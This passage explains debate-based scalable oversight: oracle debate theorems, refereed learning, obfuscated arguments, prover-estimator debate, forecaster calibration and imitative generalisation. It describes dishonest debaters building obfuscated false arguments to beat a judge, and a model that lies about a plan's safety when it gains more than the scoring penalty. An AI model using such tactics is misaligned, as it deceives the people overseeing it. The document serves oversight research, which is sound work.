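The judge has to consult the oracle at most once, even if the procedure consults it a million times. If the procedure takes T steps, the honest debater must do work proportional to T log T, so arguing for the answer takes little more work than finding it. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

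*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also counts how much the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other names a gate where the value is wrong. The judge reads the name of that gate, its value and its two inputs. For a million gates, the name takes 20 bits and the total is about 23. This assumes all-powerful debaters and a fixed function that everyone knows, such as a count of successes in a list, and nobody has such a function for predicting how the next slinky will behave from ten earlier ones.

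Experiments often give different results when repeated, and human raters often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step asks whether a particular study has a clear flaw. The first debater predicts that, say, 75% of human raters will think so. If the second debater disputes this, the judge asks a number of raters, who don't have to explain their answers, and checks whether the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

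The number of queries the judge must make depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to errors in the predictions. If every predicted probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most Kδ. The number of queries is proportional to K² and does not depend on the length of the procedure.

A constant number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge has to detect errors as small as 1 in 600, which takes about 20 million repetitions of the disputed query. This is not an estimate of how many repetitions a real debate would need, because the constants were chosen for the proof, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

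With an oracle, a debater may rely on a fact that nobody can explain, as long as the judge can check it by observation. The oracle doesn't show that what held in past cases will hold in new ones. The theorems apply to procedures whose full record people could check given enough time. If a debater makes a claim about a million particular slinkies, the opponent can name one for the judge to drop as a test, but the judge can't query the oracle about slinkies that nobody has made yet.

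A learned intuition is even harder to test, because the unexplained answers come from inside the debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same model, represents this with a second oracle that the debaters can consult but the judge can't. Both oracles may now answer "I don't know", and the debaters' oracle can answer every question the human one can, and more. For example, a language model might have learned a quick rule from its training data, while a version people could check would need as many steps as there are items in the data.

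The post assumes that the debaters can turn each of their private answers into steps that people can judge, but that this makes the argument much longer. If the AI's version has a million steps and the version for people needs the square of that, the full argument has a trillion. Ideally, the debaters would expand only the answer in dispute, but they can't do this when they know that at least one answer is wrong and neither can tell which. In the comments, one reader described "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" as a central kind of argument for this work to address.

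### When one debater is enough

A single prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge does not trust the prover. The proof of this theorem does not work when the problem involves an oracle, so a second debater may still be needed. The proof turns the problem into equations over a larger set of numbers, and the judge tests these equations at random points. If the oracle is people's judgment of whether a study is flawed, the judge cannot ask for their answer at a point that corresponds to no question.

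A result relativises if it still holds when everyone has access to an oracle. The single-prover theorem does not relativise, but the corresponding theorem for two competing debaters does. The UK AISI team considers relativising essential for any such result meant to be relevant to AI safety.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to debate's demanding assumptions that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They therefore look for cases in which a single untrusted prover is enough. One prover is enough, for example, when the procedure is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

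A list of 1,000 treatment records that the judge can look up shows why robustness helps. The prover claims that at least 75% of the treatments succeeded, when only 60% did. To make the claim look true, the prover must misreport at least 150 records, or 15% of the list. If the judge looks up 20 records at random, the chance of missing every lie is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. In general, about 3/ε checks give a 95% chance of catching a prover who lies about a share ε of the answers.

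The actual protocols are more complicated, because one query may depend on the answers to earlier ones, and the prover could lie about which queries the procedure makes. The most efficient version still needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, but it protects the judge only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also show that the judge needs only one query if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which is a simple kind of formula. They see this case as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate.

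Robustness is a reasonable assumption for a claim about an average, but much less reasonable for a claim that something never happens. If an AI system behaved well in 999,999 recorded cases and disastrously in one, a prover who lies about that one record changes the answer from "sometimes" to "never". Random checks will almost certainly miss that record, but an opponent who knows about it can point to it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work efficiently for every procedure with an oracle. The proof uses similar reasoning, that if the result depends on every answer being correct, the judge has to check them all.

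*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also covers only robust procedures. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that robustness is not enough to save queries when the prover hands over a finished proof and the judge checks it by a fixed, public procedure. Unless the judge and the prover share setup information about as long as the input, the number of queries the judge makes must grow in proportion to the number in the original procedure. The judge therefore saves queries partly by keeping the prover from knowing in advance what the judge will check.

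### Proofs about data

A debater with an unexplained claim often has something like a trained model, which takes in a case and gives a prediction. The judge may not need to know how the model works if someone can prove how accurate it is. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues study a judge with little data and a prover with more data or access to better data. The prover wants to convince the judge that its model is nearly as good as the best model of a given type.

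They show that, for some types of model, checking the prover's result takes much less data than training the model. For another broad type, the prover needs to choose which cases to examine, but random cases are enough for the judge. They also find a type for which checking takes about as much data as training, so a prover does not always help.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes how many cases this approach needs when the judge wants to know a model's error rate to within η. The judge asks the prover for the correct answers to about 1/η² cases. It must also mix in about 1/η cases whose answers it already knows, without revealing which they are, so that a prover who lies about many answers will probably get one of them wrong. For η = 1%, the prover has to answer around 10,000 cases, and the judge must already know the answers to at least 100 or so.

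Even 100 answers may be too many if each requires an experiment. Canetti and colleagues give the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, researchers may have to make and purify the proteins and then photograph them with an electron microscope. A judge comparing the models would want to check as few predictions as possible.

Their solution uses two competing provers, one of whom is honest. The judge picks random cases and asks both provers for each model's predictions and the true results. If the provers agree about everything, the judge can use their answers, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the judge chooses one disagreement, does that experiment, and believes the prover who was right about it for all the other cases too. The judge does at most one experiment, however many results the provers report.

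The provers can save effort too, because only cases where the two models' predictions differ help decide between them. Suppose the judge accepts a model whose error rate is at most 1.1 times that of the better one, plus one percentage point. Ignoring constant factors, the judge draws about 10,100 cases, and the provers need the true result for about 101 of them.

A margin of one percentage point is too coarse to compare two very accurate models. If one fails in 0.01% of cases and the other in 0.02%, the judge may want the better one, but random cases will rarely reveal a difference. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers help the judge sample from the few cases where the models disagree.

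To stop the provers from choosing these cases unfairly, the judge has them repeatedly halve any disputed total over the possible cases, as in the debate about primes. The judge can then choose a model whose error rate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the better one's, for any small ε, while checking the true answer for only one case. With a single prover, the judge would have to check almost every possible case.

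This precision takes the provers a lot of computation. If d bits describe each case, there are 2ᵈ possible cases (about a trillion when d = 40), and a prover with no prior knowledge of the models may have to look at most of them. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this much work, even when the provers can see inside the models, unless some famously hard problems are easier than expected. The provers can be fast in special settings, such as when each model depends on only a few known features.

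The table lists what each approach offers a judge.

| Approach | What the judge can settle | Queries the judge makes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) | Whether a debater carried out a long procedure correctly | A constant number, or in proportion to K² with noisy answers | One debater is honest, and people could check the full record |
| Chen and colleagues, robust version | The same, with one prover | In proportion to 1/ε in the most efficient version | The result survives a share ε of wrong answers |
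| Goldwasser and colleagues | Whether a model is accurate | About 1/η known answers, for an error rate to within η | The prover can get the true answers and does not know which ones the judge has |
| Canetti and colleagues | Which of two models is better | One | One prover is honest and can get the true answers, and the judge knows how common each kind of case is |

Refereed learning is the closest of these to a debate about an unexplained claim, because neither prover has to say why its model works. But its main protocols assume that examining the same case always gives the same result. If a treatment works 90% of the time, an honest prover may truthfully report that it worked, and the treatment may fail when the judge repeats the experiment once. The judge would then believe the wrong prover about everything else. Repeating the experiment more times reduces this risk but requires more than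 one query.

The assumption that one prover is honest may be less of a problem. Canetti and colleagues say that protocols like theirs often seem to work when both provers are selfish and have opposite aims. They also say that a related method is already used commercially, with competing parties who earn more by telling the truth.

The judge's knowledge of the cases is harder to do without. Canetti and colleagues prove that a judge who cannot choose which cases to test, or who knows nothing about the mix of cases beyond the samples, needs at least about 1/η real-world results to get within η of the better model, even with two provers. For a margin of 1 in 10,000, that is about 10,000 results. A laboratory can choose which proteins to test and decide in advance which ones matter. A developer who wants to know how an AI system will behave next year can do neither, because the situations people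 will put the system in do not exist yet.

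## When a debater distrusts an argument but cannot say why

A debater can give a complete argument, with every step open to attack, and still leave an honest opponent unable to say which step is wrong. After seeing this in their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer whose flaw neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but, much like someone who has only seen the slinky film, has no reasons for the judge to check.

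### One false step in 1,024

A simple case is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. The honest debater uses a fast test to show that it is not prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

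Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. They also give a construction in formal logic that shows how quickly a flaw can become hard to find.

Suppose a debater wants to prove a false statement F. It picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which together imply F. Because F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

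The debater then defends each claim in the same way. To support A, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, it does the same with a statement C. There are now four claims, and only one is false:

| What is true | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
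| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each further level doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one. For a 95% chance of finding it, the judge must check 973 claims.

An honest argument with 1,024 steps looks almost the same as the dishonest one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest argument. A dishonest opponent can also claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in the honest argument, just as an honest opponent does about the dishonest one.

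Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what they can verify. In complexity theory, this reduces the reach of debate from NEXP to MA, the class of problems with proofs of manageable length that a fast judge can check using random numbers.

### Thirty steps and a 4% doubt

The method for an ordinary debate is similar. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

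As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these argument trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to look at every step.

A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had spread its doubt across the steps, the way someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The evidence that these flaws are hard to find therefore comes mostly from the people who built the arguments.

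Honest arguments grew long too. Two partly written honest trees had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was between debaters who were roughly 100% and 96% sure of a step. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The writer of another honest tree, about three icebergs, expected to lose if the judge ruled on one particular step, because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

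Such small doubts matter when an argument depends on every step. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If each is 96% likely, the chance falls to about 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore make a sound argument seem probably wrong by casting a little doubt on every step, without naming a mistake.

### When the best objection is an intuition

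The honest debater could try to explain why the opponent's failure to find a mistake should count as evidence, as in the RSA example. But Barnes and Christiano point out that the debater may know this only from "an intuition based on seeing many examples", which it can't convey to the judge.

In the comments under their post, one reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, a debater who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The person replying thought debate probably works badly for "knowledge that's gained through finding patterns in data". They also mentioned imitative generalisation, in which people apply hypotheses that fit the data,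 as an attempt to fill this gap.

A debater that distrusts an argument but can't say why tells the judge that arguments of this kind usually go wrong. It can't list the cases it learned this from, so the debate about the argument ends with another unexplained claim.

An intuition can still help if it guides the debater's search for the flaw, because the judge can check the step the debater finds without trusting the intuition. In the ten-level logical argument, a debater that picks the half containing the false claim 75% of the time at each level reaches that claim in 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, of debates, which is 58 times as often as by chance. But the steps of an obfuscated argument may have little to do with the concepts the debater has learned, so the debater's intuition may not help at any level.

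### A number in place of an objection

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which the doubting side gives probabilities instead of identifying a flaw. One debater, the prover, defends an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true. If the prover thinks a probability is wrong, it has to say whether the number is too high or too low.

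In the version revised in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question with yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
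3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into an answer to the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover gains or loses the difference between this answer and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on whether it named the right direction.
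5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator says that a claim is 80% likely, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that called the 80% too high gains 0.2 on average, and one that called it too low loses 0.2. If the estimator keeps its numbers consistent to avoid that loss, any large error remains until the last round. In that round, an estimator that gave 90% to a step the human rejects loses 0.9 to a prover that called the number too high.

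The logical argument with 1,024 claims shows why the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. It gives F a probability of zero. For A and A ⇒ F, it says that exactly one is true, with equal chances for each. Each claim alone is then 50% likely, but the chance that both are true is zero, which is consistent with its estimate for F. If the estimator could give only separate probabilities, two independent claims at 50% would imply a 25% chance for F. (To avoid the same problem, Barnes and Christiano had let debaters state how likely one claim is if another is true.)

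At the next level, the estimator gives each claim a 75% chance of being true, then 87.5%, and after ten levels 1,023/1,024. If the prover says this last number is too low, it gains 1/1,024 when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. The claim is false one time in 1,024, so the prover's expected gain is zero unless it knows where the false claim is.

An honest answer earns more because of an opening reward, which the prover gets if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer. This reward is small so that it can't outweigh the later rewards, which grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the opening reward is 1/256, while the last round's can be as high as 1. Training may therefore need many debates before the advantage of a correct answer becomes noticeable.

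Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can limit the prover's average reward for false answers in this way. The estimator's numbers don't have to be correct, as long as the prover can't distinguish them from the truth. But the proof finds this estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The computing power the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number must stay small.

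The estimator must also know everything important that the prover knows. Irving wrote in an online discussion of the protocol that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

### Which arguments are stable enough

The estimator could also defeat a true argument by assigning a little doubt to each subclaim. An honest prover is sure to win only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

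If an argument needs 30 subclaims to all be true, ρ is 30. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 1 in 30 chance of being false in such a way that exactly one is always false, which leaves the argument no chance of holding. If the errors were independent, the same probabilities would give the argument about a 36% chance of holding.

Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. An opponent would have to overturn 17 of the 66 to change the result. To be certain of changing it while spreading the doubt evenly, the opponent must give each of the 66 studies about a 26% chance of being wrong, so ρ is just under 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, overturning any one of them would change the result, and ρ would be 50.

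The original 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors of the revised paper.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when they are all the prover has for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step of the proof, and prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

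### Barnes and the protocol's defenders

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of UK AISI's outline of a safety argument based on debate, asked her why. He reasoned that the protocol doesn't reward dishonest obfuscation, so perhaps the only remaining risk was rejecting some honest arguments.

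Barnes answered that the problem had always been how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that rules out these honest arguments too. She didn't think the new protocol could solve this problem for the examples from 2020.

How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge directly. They leave open how often such evidence is available and whether a judge could tell if it is independent. Ten films of the same slinky, for example, might share a camera fault.

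Barnes conceded that the problem might be rarer than she had feared. Her method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she thought exceptions were easy to find, such as Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without having seen translated texts.

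Irving agreed with her assessment and said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted studies with well-trained judges who engage deeply and get the right answer very reliably, rather than studies that look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since tested the protocol with trained language models, in what they call the first end-to-end trial. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Their tasks were reasoning problems about long texts with verifiable answers, so the trial did not test learned intuition.

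*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The prover breaks its answer into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and the prover loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and the prover must defend it in the next round. After d rounds, the judge checks a single claim.

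If the prover's main answer is false, each debate exposes it with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels of arguments like the one with 66 of 99 studies (ρ = 4, d = 3), that is at least 1 in 64, even though the full tree ends in 970,299 claims. At that rate, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing the false answer. This guarantee holds for every question, while the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training easier.

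Li and colleagues also prove a limit that supports Barnes's side of the exchange. In a ten-level tree where each claim depends on two subclaims that must both be true, ρ is 2 and ρ¹⁰ is 1,024. Even with an honest opponent's help, a judge must check at least 820 of the 1,024 claims to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the tree contains a flaw. No protocol can avoid this if the only way to learn what a human would think of a claim is to ask. The proof does not cover a debater that already has some idea of which claims are weak, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could use what the opponent knows.

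### Unexplained doubts and unexplained claims

In prover–estimator debate, an estimator that doubts a subclaim can give it a low probability, such as 30%, without explaining why. If the estimator's intuition is good, the prover can't expect to gain by challenging that number. Under the 2019 rules, the same debater would have had to name a flawed step. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent's intuition has no role because the opponent picks subclaims using only the structure of the argument.

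A prover with an unexplained claim gets much less help, because it has to break the claim into subclaims. Suppose it knows only from films that the lower end of a dropped slinky stays still at first. It can offer 99 films that all show this and propose to decide the claim by majority. This argument is very stable, with a ρ of about 2, because 50 of the films would have to be wrong to change the result. But the rule for combining subclaims must give the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. Majority vote doesn't meet this requirement, because all 99 films can be genuine and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a slinky that is bobbing up and down.

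The prover could add a subclaim that the films are representative of the disputed slinky. This raises ρ only from about 2 to about 3, so the argument is still stable. The estimator can then doubt the new subclaim, and the prover can choose it for the next round. Unless the prover can break the subclaim down further, the judge has to decide whether the films are representative without having learned anything more about springs.

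A prover with only a learned intuition can't list its past cases as subclaims. To study arguments that rest on intuition, Pfau suggested a debate about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof would be more natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this debate.

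Barnes would like a protocol that recognises when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. Judges could then trust some long, unstable arguments that current protocols reject. She adds that even this protocol would not reveal everything a model knows, because models may know things "they have no human-understandable arguments for".

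## Using what a model has learned but cannot explain

A model can be useful even when it cannot give an argument for what it has learned. People can trust its answers because it has usually been right, turn what it has learned into instructions they can follow themselves, or look for the answer inside the network. People would need these approaches most when nobody can check the answers, but all three have trouble in that case.

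### Trusting a forecaster that gives no reasons

People trust weather forecasts without following the calculations, because they can compare past forecasts with the weather. A model can build a similar record if it states probabilities and is rewarded for honesty under a proper scoring rule. Two such rules are the logarithmic score and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

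Suppose a model believes that a claim is 70% likely. The table gives its average penalty for several possible statements.

| Stated probability | Average penalty with squaring | Average penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model that believes a claim is 70% likely does best by stating 70% if the penalty is squared, but by stating 100% if it is not. In general, a model that believes p and states r has an average squared penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term does not depend on r, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

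The judge can then check how often claims the model rated at 70% turned out to be true. If about 70% of them did, the judge can treat the next claim with that rating as 70% likely to be true without hearing any reasons for the rating.

AI research is a good place to test this kind of trust, because researchers develop hunches about which ideas will work and experiments later show whether they were right. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model two competing ideas and asked which would do better on a set of tests. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. Trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool to search older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

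Wen and colleagues also compared the system with human experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 29 right, and a majority vote of five experts got 22. Choosing the best expert for each topic after the fact raised the human score to 27, two fewer than the system's. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas right, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The large test is therefore much stronger evidence than these two small ones.

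Wen and colleagues call their system a black box and can't rule out that it relies on superficial features, but they could test for particular ones. They used a language model to propose 289 features that the system might favour, such as more complicated mathematics, and checked the system's accuracy on pairs where the feature did not point to the winner. Accuracy averaged 68.5% on those pairs and 81.3% on the others, and it fell below 62% for 34 of the features. An opponent in a debate could attack a forecaster's record in the same way without knowing how the forecaster works.

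Newer models have some of this intuition without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs and asked five models to predict the new scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49).

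The figures for single tasks varied much more. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on a task about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A judge who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's result on its best task would have trusted it far too much on its worst.

A judge using a model's record needs to know how much the actual change rises with the predicted change. Bansal and colleagues report the reverse. The predicted change rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change, even for Opus 5.5, and they conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. But any honest forecaster with incomplete information will miss part of the largest changes. Dividing R² by this slope gives the figure a judge needs, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change one unit larger, the actual change was on average only about 0.8 units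 larger, so a judge should shrink its predictions slightly.

The judge also needs to know what error a bad forecaster and a perfect one would have. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated both for 1,173 AI experiments. Using the previous experiment's score as the forecast gave an error of 0.608 on their scale. They reran 24 experiments nine times each and found that random variation would give a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.211. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures.

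### Cases help more than reasoning

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found signs that these predictions depend more on past cases than on step-by-step reasoning, which debaters could perhaps lay out for a judge. They asked a model to rank proposed changes to a small language model by how much each would help, then compared its ranking with the real one using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Showing the model records of earlier experiments, with effort still low, increased it to 0.892.

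Among 13 models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them. Training can have a similar effect. The predictor in *MLE-World* (2026) learned from the results of running programs and correctly predicted the final output of 77.9% of new programs. The best general model that had only a prompt was correct for 41.1%.

Past cases can also mislead, and sometimes a little understanding is enough to see why. One change proposed in Wang and colleagues' study was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other projects, so a simple formula that averages the most similar past results predicted an improvement of 0.018. But this project already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. A language model without any records predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035. In a debate, an opponent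 could have rebutted the formula's prediction by pointing out that the project already used Muon.

A forecaster is also more useful if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought the result could not be predicted without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported. A judge could therefore have relied on the experts for the questions they considered highly predictable, but not on these models, which are older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested.

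Both debaters are usually copies of the same model, which is a problem for a judge who wants to use a record in a debate. One option is to ask the model for its probability before anyone assigns the sides, when it has no answer to defend. The judge can start from that number, and the debaters can argue about whether the disputed case resembles the cases in the record.

### When nobody will ever know the answer

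A model's long record of correct answers may be no evidence that it answers truthfully when people cannot check. Suppose a judge thinks a model is equally likely to be reporting the truth or reporting whatever people would conclude. Both policies give the same answers to questions that people can check properly, so even a thousand correct answers leave the judge's odds even. Testing the model on a new sample of checkable questions would not change those odds either.

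If a model predicts that an experiment will fail, people may not run it, and then nobody will find out whether the model was wrong. A model that is better at discrediting good ideas than at predicting results could therefore keep a perfect record. People could correct this incentive by running a random tenth of the rejected experiments and counting each result ten times. The average penalty for a false forecast would then be the same as if they ran every experiment. This works for cheap experiments but not for a plan that might cause a disaster.

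A proper scoring rule also depends on the model caring only about its score. Suppose a model believes that a plan is 10% likely to be safe but says 90%. Under the Brier score, this lie raises its expected penalty by (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.64. If the model values what it would gain from the plan at more than 0.64, it will do better by lying, even if its previous 10,000 forecasts were honest. People can raise the penalty, but this only helps if they eventually learn whether the plan was safe and can still penalise the model.

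### Turning data into instructions

In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that debate handles learned rules of thumb inefficiently because the judge would have to go through all the training data to check a debater's claim that a rule worked on it. Nobody can do that for every such claim. Imitative generalisation is a proposal to do most of this work once, before anyone asks the question. Barnes describes it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post about her work with Christiano, and calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

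People start with a set of labelled examples and want labels for a new set that may be different. For photographs of dogs, x is a picture, y is the breed, and z is a text that explains how to recognise each breed. The simplified method has five steps:

1. People compare possible texts and say which seem more plausible in themselves. A model learns to predict these judgements, which gives a log prior, log P(z).
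2. People say how likely a label is for a given picture if the text is correct. A model learns to predict these judgements too, which gives log P(y | x, z).
3. A search looks for the text with the highest total score on the labelled pictures.
4. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the new pictures.
5. A model learns to imitate those labels and labels the remaining new pictures.

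The total score in the third step is

log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where the sum runs over all the labelled pictures. The text with the highest score is the one that people would consider most probable if they could study all the data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

With ordinary training, the network's own generalisation determines how it handles unfamiliar pictures. In imitative generalisation, people decide how to extend what was learned to those pictures, with the help of the text. The models only have to imitate people on the kinds of examples used in training.

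### The husky on the grass

In Barnes's example, every labelled husky is on snow, so an ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". People find it more sensible that "husky" refers to a kind of dog.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 100 labelled pictures and three possible texts:

- "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf." People give this a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and readers of the text give the correct label an average probability of 95%.
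- "A picture with snow in it shows a husky." The prior is 1 in 1,000,000, but readers give the correct label 97%, because snow is easier to recognise than a breed.
- "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the huskies in these pictures happen to be on snow." The prior is 1 in 10,000,000 because the text makes an extra claim, and readers give the correct label 99%.

To get the total score for the first text, add ln(1/1,000), which is −6.9, to 100 × ln(0.95), which is −5.1. (This treats 95% as the same for every picture.) The totals are:

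| Text | Log prior | Total with 100 pictures | Total with 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | −6.9 | −12.0 | −58.2 |
| Snow | −13.8 | −16.9 | −44.3 |
| Wolf-like dog that happens to be on snow | −16.1 | −17.1 | −26.2 |

With 100 pictures, the first text wins. A labeller who reads it will probably label a husky on grass correctly, while someone using the snow rule would not.

With 1,000 pictures, the snow rule beats the plain description of the dog because the prior counts only once, while every additional picture adds to the advantage of the rule that fits slightly better. Enough pictures can therefore outweigh human common sense, even when the rule is bad. The third text does better than both because it uses the information about snow and explains that the snow is an accident of how the pictures were collected. But if the search never finds this text, the method will choose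 the snow rule.

The prior can also count against a true rule. Many Viennese doctors would have thought it very improbable that their own hands were spreading childbed fever. If people give a true rule a prior probability of one in a million, the data have to favour it by nearly 14 units of log-likelihood to make it as probable as a rule they find obvious.

### Debate as a way to read a very long text

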